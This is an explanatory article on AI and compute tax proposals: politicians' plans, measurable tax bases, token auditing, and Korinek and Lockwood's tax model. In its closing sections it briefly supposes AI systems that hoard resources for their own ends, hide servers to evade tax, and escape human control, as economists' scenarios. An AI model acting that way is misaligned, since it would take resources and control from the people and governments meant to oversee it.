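Nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress by May 18, according to Bloomberg Government, although several politicians had outlined one. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process. His campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood wanted roughly the reverse, a token tax on consumers that exempts AI used in production.

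Steyer did not specify his fraction, which would greatly affect the size of the tax. If his unit of data is a token and an AI company charges $10 per million tokens, Amodei's tax would add 30 cents per million tokens. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000, or a hundred times the price.

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for new taxes on wealth and data centers in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026), which her office posted on May 27. A day later, Representative Greg Casar of Texas posted an article proposing to fund jobs with a tax on tokens and the computing power behind them. Casar wanted AI providers to pay the tax, at a higher rate when big corporations use the AI.

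| Who proposed or supported it | Tax base | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI companies' revenue from the use of their models | Redistribution |
| Bernie Sanders, October 2025 | Large corporations that replace workers with machines | Help for workers harmed by AI |
| Andrew Yang, March 2026 | AI, probably through Amodei's token tax | Preserving jobs, a basic income and lower taxes on work |
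| OpenAI, April 2026 | Capital gains, corporate income, returns from AI and possibly automated labor | Keeping Social Security and other programs funded |
| John Arnold, spring 2026 | Compute | Lower taxes on work |
| Simon Johnson, May 2026 | Compute | Slower automation |
| Tom Steyer, by May 2026 | Data that AI companies process for corporate customers | A public investment fund |
| Elizabeth Warren, May 2026 | Wealth and data centers | Sharing the gains from AI |
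| Greg Casar, May 2026 | Tokens and compute | Jobs |

Johnson's aim conflicts with most of the others because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI raises less money, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out. Arnold needs large, steady revenue to pay for tax cuts, so he would want firms to keep buying compute after the tax took effect.

### Trump and the turn toward public ownership

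In June the debate moved from taxing AI companies to owning part of them. On June 2, Sanders announced a plan for a one-time tax that leading AI companies would pay in stock. The public would receive half of their shares through a national investment fund, according to New York Times extracts on TaxProf Blog. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Half the company would be worth $500 billion at that top figure.

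Altman had been pitching a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders spoke, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump took up the idea on June 5, telling reporters that a small stake in the largest AI companies would be "almost" a partnership with the American public (Axios' *Trump*, 2026). Five days later he said he would meet the top 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public," and that he expected them to agree. Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) described this as an apparent reference to a government stake.

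Michel listed Trump's remark beside Yang's and Johnson's proposals as part of a "cross-party consensus" for new taxes. That is misleading, because Trump was talking about ownership and voluntary agreement. Members of both parties wanted the public to share in the profits of AI, but they had not agreed on a tax.

Government ownership and a compute tax would also affect automation differently. A firm choosing between an analyst and an AI service would pay the same price for the service whether or not the government owned shares in its maker, so a government stake would not slow automation. It might even encourage the government to speed automation up. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired Sanders's plan, acknowledge that a stake would align the Treasury with investors who want to protect the value of their shares.

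On the day of Trump's second remark, Anthropic announced $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should promise economic support to people AI hurts financially, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the coalition differed from that of 2017

The main change since 2017 was that some of the companies that would owe the tax were open to it. The robotics industry had welcomed the European Parliament's vote against even studying a robot tax. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were discussing taxes on their own industry. By September, Fortune (2026) had reported that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on the company's token use. Gates, who had started the earlier debate, was by then calling for a tax on tokens as well as robots.

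The executives risked little by supporting the idea. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to a particular tax in its paper, and Yang wrote that the AI lobby had collected $185 million, which made lawmakers afraid to cross it. Amodei's warning about a mob also suggests that some of the support was meant to avoid something worse. Still, the support made the old charge of hostility to technology harder to use, because a senator who proposed a 3 percent token tax could answer it by quoting the head of Anthropic.

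Sanders, Warren and Casar were on the political left, like most of the Europeans who had voted to study a robot tax. Arnold and Khosla were wealthy investors who wanted lower taxes on work. Many of the opponents had also opposed the robot tax. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the compute tax back to Gates and rejects it for similar reasons, and the Tax Foundation opposed both taxes.

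Fear of losing work had also spread to people with office jobs. The Miami Herald carried a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June in which half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. In February the payments company Block had cut nearly half its staff and cited AI. Altman warned, though, that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

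The measured effect on jobs was much smaller than people feared. Goldman Sachs estimated in April that AI was reducing US payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, according to Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*. That is 192,000 jobs a year, whereas Bunn and Muresiano count about 63 million hires and as many departures in the US economy in 2025. Most supporters of a compute tax were preparing for job losses they expected, as Gates had been in 2017.

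### Office work without a machine to count

In 2017 Gates could point to a robot on a factory floor. A firm that uses AI for office work may have no such machine on site for a tax office to find. Its employees send requests to a data center, where the same chips might draft a contract for one customer and check insurance claims for another a second later. Those chips do not belong to the firm whose workers were displaced.

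Often no worker is dismissed either. Yang said in June that his company, Noble Mobile, was using AI instead of hiring junior analysts and engineers. "The easiest people to fire are the people you haven’t hired yet," he told CNBC, as quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI CEO On CNBC* (2026). De Blasio's 2019 plan to charge companies for jobs they eliminated would probably have missed this kind of automation. A token tax would cover it because the company still has to buy the AI.

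Zak Kidd, the founder of the technology firm AskHumans, drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to tax humanoid robots for each task they take over from a person. His example was a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a robot that costs $2 an hour. If the $28 is her wage, a tax equal to the payroll tax on it would add about $4.28, and the robot would still cost only $6.28 an hour. Kidd told Angelo that taxing AI raises too many logistical questions because it is hard to tell where the software's work stops and the employee's begins. A compute tax avoids that problem only because it charges both the analyst who uses AI to check her own work and the company that uses it to avoid hiring her.

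## What exactly would be taxed, and can it be measured?

A government can tax automation when a firm dismisses a worker, when a data center buys chips or draws electricity, or when an AI company bills a customer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes four taxes on employers that automate work, twelve on data centers and chips, and ten on AI companies and their products.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that a tax base has to suit the purpose of the tax and that officials have to be able to verify it from records. These requirements often conflict. Lost jobs would suit a tax meant to help displaced workers, but no record shows why a job disappeared. A data center's electricity use can be metered accurately, but the meter doesn't show whether the computers were replacing clerks or animating a film.

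### A judgment or a meter reading

Suppose Alder Insurance and Birch Insurance each employ ten claims clerks at $50,000 a year, and each starts spending $200,000 a year on AI. Alder dismisses its clerks, while Birch keeps its clerks, who now handle twice as many claims.

Under de Blasio's 2019 plan, Birch would owe nothing. Alder would owe five years of payroll tax on ten jobs, or $382,500, but only if officials could show that AI took over the clerks' work. A robot tax requires a similar judgment because it is meant for machines that do a person's job. Varoufakis pointed out that officials might also have to invent a salary for the robot.

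With a compute tax, officials read the amount of computing from a meter or an invoice and multiply it by the tax rate. They don't need to know what happened to the clerks, so Alder and Birch owe the same.

The drawback is that Birch pays as much tax for using AI to help its clerks as Alder pays for using AI to replace its own. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to compute taxes partly because AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes complements them. This is a bigger problem if the tax is meant to protect jobs than if it is meant to raise revenue, since Birch has also gained from AI. Congress could exempt firms that keep their staff, but officials would then have to find out why Alder's staff had shrunk, and the tax would lose its main advantage.

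### Seven possible tax bases

| Tax base | Who pays | Record for the tax office | How a firm could avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | The firm that owns it | Equipment records, plus a legal definition of a robot | Buy a machine outside the definition, or use software |
| Displaced worker | The former employer | Payroll records, plus a finding that a machine took the job | Wait for workers to retire, or give another reason for the cuts |
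| Chips and data centers | The owner or importer | Invoices, customs records and property tax rolls | Rent chips in another country, or keep old ones longer |
| Computing time or FLOPs | The cloud company or its customer | Rental bills and logs of chip use | Build a private data center, or send the work abroad |
| Electricity | The data center operator | Utility meter | Generate power on site if the law covers only purchased power, or move |
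| Tokens | The AI company | Usage logs kept for billing | Change how the model divides text, or underreport; customers can run their own models |
| AI revenue | The AI company | Sales accounts and invoices | Sell AI as part of a larger product, or book the sales abroad |

Albrecht borrows a distinction from Korinek and Lockwood between a tax on chips, which applies to a stock of equipment, and a tax on computing time, which applies to a flow. The first is like a car registration fee, which is the same however far the owner drives, and the second is like a road toll. Officials can trace advanced chips fairly easily, since few companies make them and a single server can cost as much as a house. But under a chip tax, a university would owe as much on a server that sits idle every night as a company would on one that runs constantly.

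Cloud companies already bill customers for computing time. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on these purchases would encourage large firms to build their own data centers instead of buying computing time. The government could tax internal use as well, but there would be no sale price to take a percentage of, so it would have to charge a fixed amount per hour. A new chip does far more work in an hour than a five-year-old one, which is a reason to count FLOPs, the basic steps of arithmetic, instead of hours.

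A language model performs roughly two FLOPs per token for each active parameter, which is a stored number the model uses to process that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOPs per token. Irwin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both used FLOPs to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. Those rules rely on an estimate of the computing used in training, which can be rough unless the model is close to the threshold. A tax would need a full count for every billing period. The law would also have to say which operations count, because many models can run partly on integer arithmetic, which involves no floating-point operations.

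Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it. Taxing it would also cover model training, which a token tax misses. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would charge data centers larger than one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. However, the same data center may run AI models, store family photos and answer web searches. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity for a search engine should count as AI use if the results later help to train a model. A tax on all data center electricity avoids that question, but it also taxes uses unrelated to AI, such as photo storage.

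A revenue tax needs no new measurement because AI companies already have to record revenue for their accounts, but it is vulnerable to companies recording that revenue in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that buys its AI from a foreign company. Moving the servers abroad does not reduce what the country collects from a tax on AI sales within its borders, because of how Wossnig defines the tax. But when the company can more easily book its income in a low-tax country, the government's revenue from AI and other capital falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. Wossnig chose plausible values for the company's behavior instead of measuring it, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

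### Ten clerks under each tax

The case of Alder's ten clerks shows how much these bases differ. Alder spent $538,250 a year on them, including its half of the payroll tax. If each clerk was single and took only the standard deduction, the federal government collected about $114,500 a year in payroll and income tax on their wages. The clerks are assumed not to find other work.

Alder now pays an AI company $200,000 a year, which buys 20 billion tokens at $10 per million. Assume that the AI company spends half of the money on computing and that its model has 100 billion active parameters.

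The $100,000 of computing also has to be converted into chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost. Spreading the up-front cost over five years and adding the running cost gives $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, $100,000 a year pays for about 12 kilowatts of data center capacity, including servers that cost $300,000 new. Running at full power, this capacity uses about 103,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

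Alder saves $338,250 a year and, if it keeps the saving as profit, pays about $71,000 more in corporate tax. The government is still short by about $43,500. The table shows what each tax would raise at an example rate, and the rate needed to fill this gap. It ignores any deduction for the new tax.

| Tax base | Amount of the base | Tax at an example rate | Rate that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
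| Physical robots | None | $0 | No rate would |
| Imputed wages (Gates's unit of labor) | $500,000 a year | $76,500 a year at 15.3% | 8.7% |
| Displaced workers | 10 jobs | $382,500 once, for five years of payroll tax | $4,350 a year per job |
| Chips | $300,000 of servers | $30,000 once, at 10% | 72% |
| Computing time | $100,000 a year | $10,000 a year at 10% | 43% |
| FLOPs | 4,000 quintillion a year | $10,000 a year at $2.50 per quintillion | $10.87 per quintillion |
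| Electricity | 103,000 kilowatt-hours a year | $1,030 a year at 1 cent | 42 cents |
| Tokens | 20 billion a year | $10,000 a year at 50 cents per million | $2.17 per million |
| AI revenue | $200,000 a year | $6,000 a year at 3% | 22% |

The token rate is the most that the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging, according to BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The 3 percent on revenue is Amodei's figure, and the 1 cent on electricity comes from the bill that Leddy describes. The rates for chips, computing time and FLOPs are only illustrations.

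At these rates, none of the charges on computing or AI sales would fill a quarter of the gap, and none would lead Alder to keep its clerks. The electricity tax raises the least because it adds only about 1 percent to the cost of computing. To fill the gap, it would have to reach 42 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what large customers usually pay for the electricity itself. A tax on AI revenue could fill the gap at a lower percentage than a tax on chips or computing time because revenue also includes the money that goes to the AI company's profit, research and staff.

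A robot tax limited to physical machines would raise nothing from Alder. Irwin and colleagues' token tax would also raise nothing, because they, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else.

### Which computing counts as AI?

A meter records how much computing took place, but officials still have to decide which computing to tax. Albrecht asks whether a compute tax would cover a chip that renders a video game, a laptop that runs code, or a phone that corrects spelling, and what happens if a data center does the same work. He expects firms would escape a narrow definition by relabeling their computing, while a broad definition would cover everything with a processor.

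A one-megawatt minimum would exempt most household devices, including phones and games consoles, but the tax would still apply to games that a large data center renders and streams to players. The minimum would also exempt a good deal of business AI. AI needs about 12 kilowatts to do Alder's work, so a firm could replace some 850 such clerks with AI on its own servers before it reached one megawatt.

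Taxes on tokens and revenue are hard to apply to ordinary cloud software. Suppose a company adds an AI writing assistant to its word processor and raises the monthly price from $20 to $25. The AI revenue might be the extra $5, or much more if most customers now subscribe for the assistant. The company could also say the assistant is free and the extra $5 pays for better spell-checking.

Faivre and Cen suggest relying on a company's own marketing. If a company advertised an AI product, the government could tax all of its data center activity. Companies would then have a reason not to exaggerate how much AI they use. But some would drop the word "AI" from their advertisements, and a bank that uses AI only for its own paperwork has no reason to advertise it.

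A firm can avoid both taxes by running a model on its own machines. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware, but they treat both as research projects. The bill described in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) would instead charge a company that deploys an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs. If Alder downloaded a model, officials would have to make the same judgment about its clerks as under a displacement tax.

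### Why token counts vary

Bloomberg Government reported that Holtz-Eakin has asked how anyone can identify one token when digital data "can be multiplied, divided, rearranged" without limit. Within a single model, tokens can be counted exactly, because a program called a tokenizer divides text into pieces from a fixed list, and each piece is a token. But different models use different lists. One tokenizer might treat "reimbursement" as one token, while another divides it into three tokens, "re", "imburse" and "ment".

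The count also depends on the language. Developers usually build the list from pieces of text common in their training data, much of which is English, so words in other languages tend to break into more pieces. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some languages with little training data take 10 to 15 times as many. If Alder's customers wrote in Mandarin, its 20 billion tokens could become 40 to 60 billion, and Cuban's charge would rise from $10,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000 for the same claims. A percentage tax would not solve this, because customers who pay by the token already pay more in those languages.

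AI companies can also change the count on purpose. Wossnig reports that Dave Friedman objected to Cuban's proposal because providers write their own tokenizers and can shrink the count without changing the activity. For example, Alder's provider could add common phrases such as "please find attached" to its list of tokens. If this halved the number of tokens, the provider could double the price of each one. Alder would still pay $200,000 for the same work, but Cuban's charge would fall from $10,000 to $5,000.

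A provider could not do this every month, since it would have to train its model to use the new list. But it could stop selling tokens and charge Alder for each claim the model handles. Wossnig concludes that a token is a weak tax base and that a share of AI revenue would work better.

Casar told the DealBook newsletter that his bill would tax the higher of two measures, tokens and AI revenue, to stop companies from changing the definition of a token, according to TaxProf Blog. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* explains that the token measure uses the market value of tokens instead of their number, so a company would gain little by splitting text differently. The measure also covers tokens that a company gives away. At the bill's starting rates, a company with $100 million of AI sales would owe $3 million on its revenue. If it processed tokens worth $200 million because half of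 its use was free, it would owe $4 million on the tokens instead, though someone would have to estimate what the free tokens were worth.

### How could a tax office check the count?

AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, as Casar pointed out in The American Prospect. Irwin and colleagues worry that a company might give its customers one count and the tax office a lower one. The same text can often be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a company could report the split with the fewest tokens. It could secretly use a cheaper model than the customer ordered. It could also leave out reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem and the customer often never sees.

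They propose an audit in three stages, with the cloud company that runs the model acting as an intermediary:

1. The cloud company keeps its own record of token use, and the tax office compares it with the AI company's report. They call this a black-box audit because the cloud company cannot see how the model works inside.
2. If that fails, the tax office uses a norm, meaning the average number of tokens that a similar model needs for a request. Norway taxes oil companies in a similar way, using an official oil price in place of the price that a company reports. Each language could have its own norm.
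3. If the norm also fails, outside auditors examine how the model generated its text. This white-box audit should be the most accurate, but it requires the AI company to share trade secrets.

Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request, and a company reports 300 million tokens for a million requests. The tax office could tax it on a billion. This would catch a company that hid 700 million tokens, but it would also overcharge an honest company whose model gives short answers. It would miss a company that used 3,000 tokens per request but reported 1,000.

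The audit is still mostly a research plan. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the black-box audit or worked out reliable norms, so a government that started today would need the white-box audit. They nevertheless rate the token tax "high" for auditability in their comparison of robot taxes. The intermediary is also not always independent. Google, for instance, runs its models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a company, which would then be checking its own reports.

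Their tax may not need most of this machinery. Like Amodei's token tax, it would be a percentage of what customers pay, so a tax office could check the company's invoices against its bank records, as it does for other sales taxes. A company that left tokens off an invoice would also lose the payment for them. An exact token count would matter much more if the tax were a fixed charge per token.

### Tokens or FLOPs?

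Irwin and colleagues concede that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens. A cloud company can estimate FLOPs from the type of chip and the hours it ran, without looking at anyone's text. Irwin and colleagues still prefer a token tax because it would let officials set different rates for different kinds of models, and because they think tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces.

They give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If engineers improve the model so that it needs half as many FLOPs, it still writes the same website and displaces the same work. The FLOP tax falls by half, while the number of tokens stays the same.

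This is a good argument for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If competition forces the AI company to pass on its lower costs, the price of the 1,000 tokens will fall, and so will the tax on them. The number of tokens per website can also change. A newer model might write the same website in 600 tokens, or it might use 5,000 reasoning tokens first and write a better one.

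They also suggest combining the two taxes. A FLOP tax could cover training and models that firms run on their own machines, and a token tax could cover sales to customers. The government would need to give a credit for the FLOP tax already paid, or customers who bought tokens would pay tax twice on the same computing.

### A fixed charge or a percentage of the price?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, with AI has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the decline at about 47 percent a quarter.

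Suppose a government charges a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens when the price is $10. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the tax goes from 10 percent of the price to 130 percent without any vote in Congress. A tax set at 10 percent of the price would instead fall from $1 to 8 cents per million tokens.

| Time since the tax began | Price per million tokens | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Tax at 10% of the price |
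|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $1.00 | 10% | $1.00 |
| 3 months | $5.27 | $1.00 | 19% | $0.53 |
| 6 months | $2.77 | $1.00 | 36% | $0.28 |
| 9 months | $1.46 | $1.00 | 68% | $0.15 |
| 12 months | $0.77 | $1.00 | 130% | $0.08 |

The estimated 13-fold decline is in the cost of a given level of performance, but the table counts all of it as a fall in the price of tokens. Part of it may come from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. If the number of tokens and the price per token each fell 3.6-fold, the fixed charge would rise to only 36 percent of the price.

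*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, which would raise the fixed charge to between 50 and 100 percent of the price if the whole decline came from cheaper tokens. The paper also cites an estimate of only 3.2-fold for one mathematics test, but even that would push the charge above 30 percent. Congress rarely changes a tax rate every year, let alone every quarter. It could tie the charge to an official average price, but the tax would then work much like a percentage tax with a delay.

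A fixed charge is also, from the start, a higher percentage tax on cheap models than on expensive ones. Cuban's 50 cents per million tokens is 2 percent of the price for a model that costs $25 per million, but 167 percent for one that costs 30 cents. Cuban wants the tax to make large AI operators more efficient, and it would discourage them from wasting tokens. But the highest rates would fall on the cheap models that people use for simple tasks, such as sorting email.

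A percentage tax avoids these problems, but it tracks spending on AI rather than the work AI does. If the price of tokens fell 13-fold, Alder's bill would drop from $200,000 to about $15,400, and Amodei's 3 percent tax would drop from $6,000 to about $460, even though the ten clerks would still be out of work. Cuban's charge would still raise $10,000 if Alder used the same number of tokens. That would be 65 percent of the tokens' new price, but the AI and the tax together would cost Alder only about $25,400 a year, compared with $538,250 for the clerks.

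## Is the case for taxing compute stronger than the case for taxing robots?

As long as people do much of the work, the economic case for taxing compute is probably weaker than the case for taxing robots. Nearly every industry uses compute, often for work that replaces nobody, and AI is getting cheaper so fast that a modest tax would hardly delay automation. Officials can measure compute more easily than lost jobs, but that does not make it a good thing to tax. The case for taxing compute becomes much stronger if machines take over almost all work.

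### From wages to consumption to capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how the best taxes would change across two stages. In a post-labor economy, machines do almost all the work, but people own the machines and consume the output. In an AI-run economy, AI systems also use up most of what they produce, for instance by building more data centers and power plants for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood do not claim that either stage is certain, and they note that people may keep paying for some human work even if machines become extremely capable.

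| Economy | Taxes on wages | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital, including compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| Post-labor | Irrelevant | Main role | Supporting role |
| AI-run | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main role |

A government cannot raise much by taxing wages if hardly anyone earns them, or by taxing consumption if people consume only a small share of what the economy produces.

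### How much can a tax on wages raise?

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most a government could raise by taxing wages. Let *s* be labor's share of output, *t* the tax rate on wages, and *e* the elasticity of labor supply.

1. Workers receive a share *s* of output, so the tax raises *t* × *s* × output.
2. A higher tax leads people to work less. Hours are proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*.
3. Fewer hours reduce output, but only partly, because the machines keep running. In the standard model they use, output is proportional to hours raised to the power *s*, and therefore to (1 − *t*)^(*e* × *s*).
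4. Revenue is then proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*)^(*e* × *s*), which is highest when *t* = 1 / (1 + *e* × *s*).
5. Multiplying this rate by labor's share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output: *s* / (1 + *e* × *s*).

As capital's share approaches 100 percent, *s* approaches zero, and so does the maximum revenue, because even a 100 percent tax could not collect more than people earn. The table uses an elasticity of 0.7, as Acemoglu and his colleagues did.

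| Labor's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 45% | 76% | 34% |
| 30% | 83% | 25% |
| 10% | 93% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |

Federal, state and local governments in the United States together collect about 25 percent of GDP. If labor's share of GDP fell to 30 percent, a tax on wages alone could still raise that much, but only at a rate of 83 percent. In this model, people taxed at that rate would work about 70 percent fewer hours than without the tax.

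These limits are shares of output, and AI may make output much larger. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) illustrates this with an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economic team, which by then included Korinek. In that scenario, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 32.4 percent while labor's share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, so total wages hardly change. A 25 percent tax on wages would raise about the same amount of money as before, but its revenue would fall from 15 to about 11 percent of GDP.

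Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that total wages could rise even as labor's share of income falls. But the gap between workers and owners of capital would still widen, and they expect a government that cares about inequality to look for revenue beyond taxes on labor.

### Why tax consumption instead of compute?

In a post-labor economy, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax what people consume. A 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent levy on existing savings. Either way, someone with $1,000 can buy only $800 worth of goods. So the tax would still raise money from machine owners when nobody earned a wage. It would also fall on retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings, which is one reason a sudden increase would be unpopular.

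A consumption tax also does not penalize saving. Suppose someone invests $100 at 10 percent for 30 years and ends up with $1,745. The consumption tax takes a fifth of what the money can buy, the same proportion as if the investor had spent the $100 at once. But a 20 percent tax on each year's return would leave $1,006, or 42 percent less. People who expect such a tax on returns will save less, so the economy will have fewer machines.

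Korinek and Lockwood class a compute tax as a tax on capital because chips and data centers are equipment that investors buy in the hope of a return. The tax would also break the production efficiency rule against taxing what firms use to make other things. In a shorter article, they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution," which would have made railways and machinery more expensive and slowed the growth that pays for public services.

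They accept a token tax in a post-labor economy only if it falls on final consumers. In New York Times extracts on TaxProf Blog, Lockwood thinks the government could tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter, but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. The government would tax the advertiser's profits instead. A value-added tax already makes this distinction, because businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy and consumers do not.

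Albrecht, the chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that such a token tax is an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, not a compute tax. That raises the question of why AI needs a separate tax. Bloomberg Government reports that Lockwood is open to one and Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation is skeptical, but that both see broad consumption taxes as a good way to replace lost revenue from labor. Korinek and Lockwood offer a practical reason for a separate tax. Digital services are easy to monitor, and when rates are high, it can help to tax such things more heavily than things people can buy on the black market.

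They allow some exceptions to their advice against taxing compute:

- **Limits on consumption taxes.** If evasion or politics keeps these taxes too low, a tax on capital can help reduce inequality. They call compute taxes a "secondary option" for this reason.
- **Monopoly profits.** If a chipmaker earns far more than it needs to justify its investments, the government can tax the excess without reducing the supply of chips. This is a tax on the company that makes compute, not on the firms that use it.
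- **The direction of research.** While people still do much of the work, a tax on technology that replaces them may encourage companies to develop tools that help them instead. Korinek made this argument with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, in 2025. It stops working once human labor has lost most of its value, because better tools would then do little for wages.

The argument about research is the best case for an early compute tax within their framework. But a company that develops tools to help nurses needs compute too, so a tax on all compute would be a poor way to encourage such tools.

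### If AI systems keep what they produce

Consumption taxes fail in an AI-run economy if most output never reaches a consumer. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this could happen if a few people owned nearly all AI and already had everything they wanted, or if AI systems accumulated resources for their own purposes. The corporate tax could fail as well. Under expensing, which lets companies deduct investments immediately, an AI company that earns $10 billion and spends it all on servers has no taxable profit.

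A government would then have to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting from a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. They find that the best annual tax rate equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value consumption next year than this year. If people value next year's consumption at 96 percent of this year's, the rate is 4 percent.

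The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital, like a wealth tax, and not only to the year's income. In the paper's example, $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, after subtracting what the AI spends on itself. The tax takes $4.80, about a quarter of the $20 gain. The table shows how much people would receive each year at different rates, starting from $100 of capital.

| Annual tax rate | First year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
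|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.20 | $6.70 | $38 | $211 |
| 4% | $4.80 | $19.80 | $81 | $335 |
| 11% | $13.20 | $25.50 | $49 | $95 |
| 25% | $30.00 | $10.50 | $3.60 | $1.30 |

A 25 percent tax takes more than the capital earns, so the capital stock shrinks every year. Choosing between 4 and 11 percent is harder, because people receive more at 11 percent for about the first 13 years but much less later.

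The 4 percent result depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people once they are richer. Fast growth is a reason to wait, since untaxed capital will grow and yield more tax later, but also a reason to tax more now, since people will need the money less when they are richer. Korinek and Lockwood's main calculation assumes that these two effects cancel out. They consider it more realistic that the second is stronger, in which case standard values give a rate of about 11 percent. That would take more than 60 percent of each year's gain, so the often-quoted 4 percent is a low estimate by their own reasoning.

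They also assume that the AI reinvests the same proportion of its resources whatever the tax rate. If the AI hid its servers or spent more on itself to avoid the tax, the tax would raise less. If a government or charity already ran the AI for people's benefit, it could pay out 4 percent a year without a tax.

### Weinzierl's doubts

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, responded to an earlier draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He thought the tax changes they proposed were less radical than they suggested, because most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and the US income tax exempts so much saving that, for most households, it resembles a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood now make a similar point and thank him for it.

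Weinzierl considered the loss of work a bigger problem than the choice of tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same payment, but Weinzierl doubted that a large basic income would be enough to help societies adjust. He suggested using the revenue to subsidize wages for work that people find meaningful, even if nobody pays for it today. Korinek and Lockwood would make payments depend on work only if it has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships and a structure to the day. Shiller and Gates would probably say that work does have such overlooked benefits.

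Weinzierl was also less worried about taxing capital. Nearly every country taxes dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the standard advice, and he argued that these taxes make the economic system seem more legitimate to the public. He thought this benefit could easily outweigh the loss of some investment in a world of great abundance. His argument supports taxing the owners of AI, but it does not show that a tax on compute would be better than a tax on their profits or shares.

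His sharpest question was why an AI that people no longer control would "allow" them to tax its owners, and he doubted that taxation would mean much by then. Korinek and Lockwood's tax works only if the government can still collect from machines that own nearly everything. A government worried about this might want to establish the tax, or buy shares in AI companies, long before doing so is warranted under the economic model.

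### Drug discovery and weather forecasts

Pascual Restrepo objects to a compute tax mainly because compute has too many uses. He told The Wall Street Journal that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS, and a compute tax would make all of them more expensive. A tax on robot arms would mostly affect factories and warehouses, while a compute tax would charge a hospital that uses AI to read scans the same rate as a call center that uses it to replace staff.

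Restrepo does not oppose higher taxes on machines in general. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) uses estimates he made with Acemoglu to argue for taxing workers and machines equally. That argument supports a higher tax on all equipment, including computers, but not a special tax on one kind.

Congress could exempt medical research and weather forecasting from a compute tax, but Albrecht expects every exemption to attract lobbyists. Officials would also have to know what each chip was doing, which the tax was supposed to make unnecessary.

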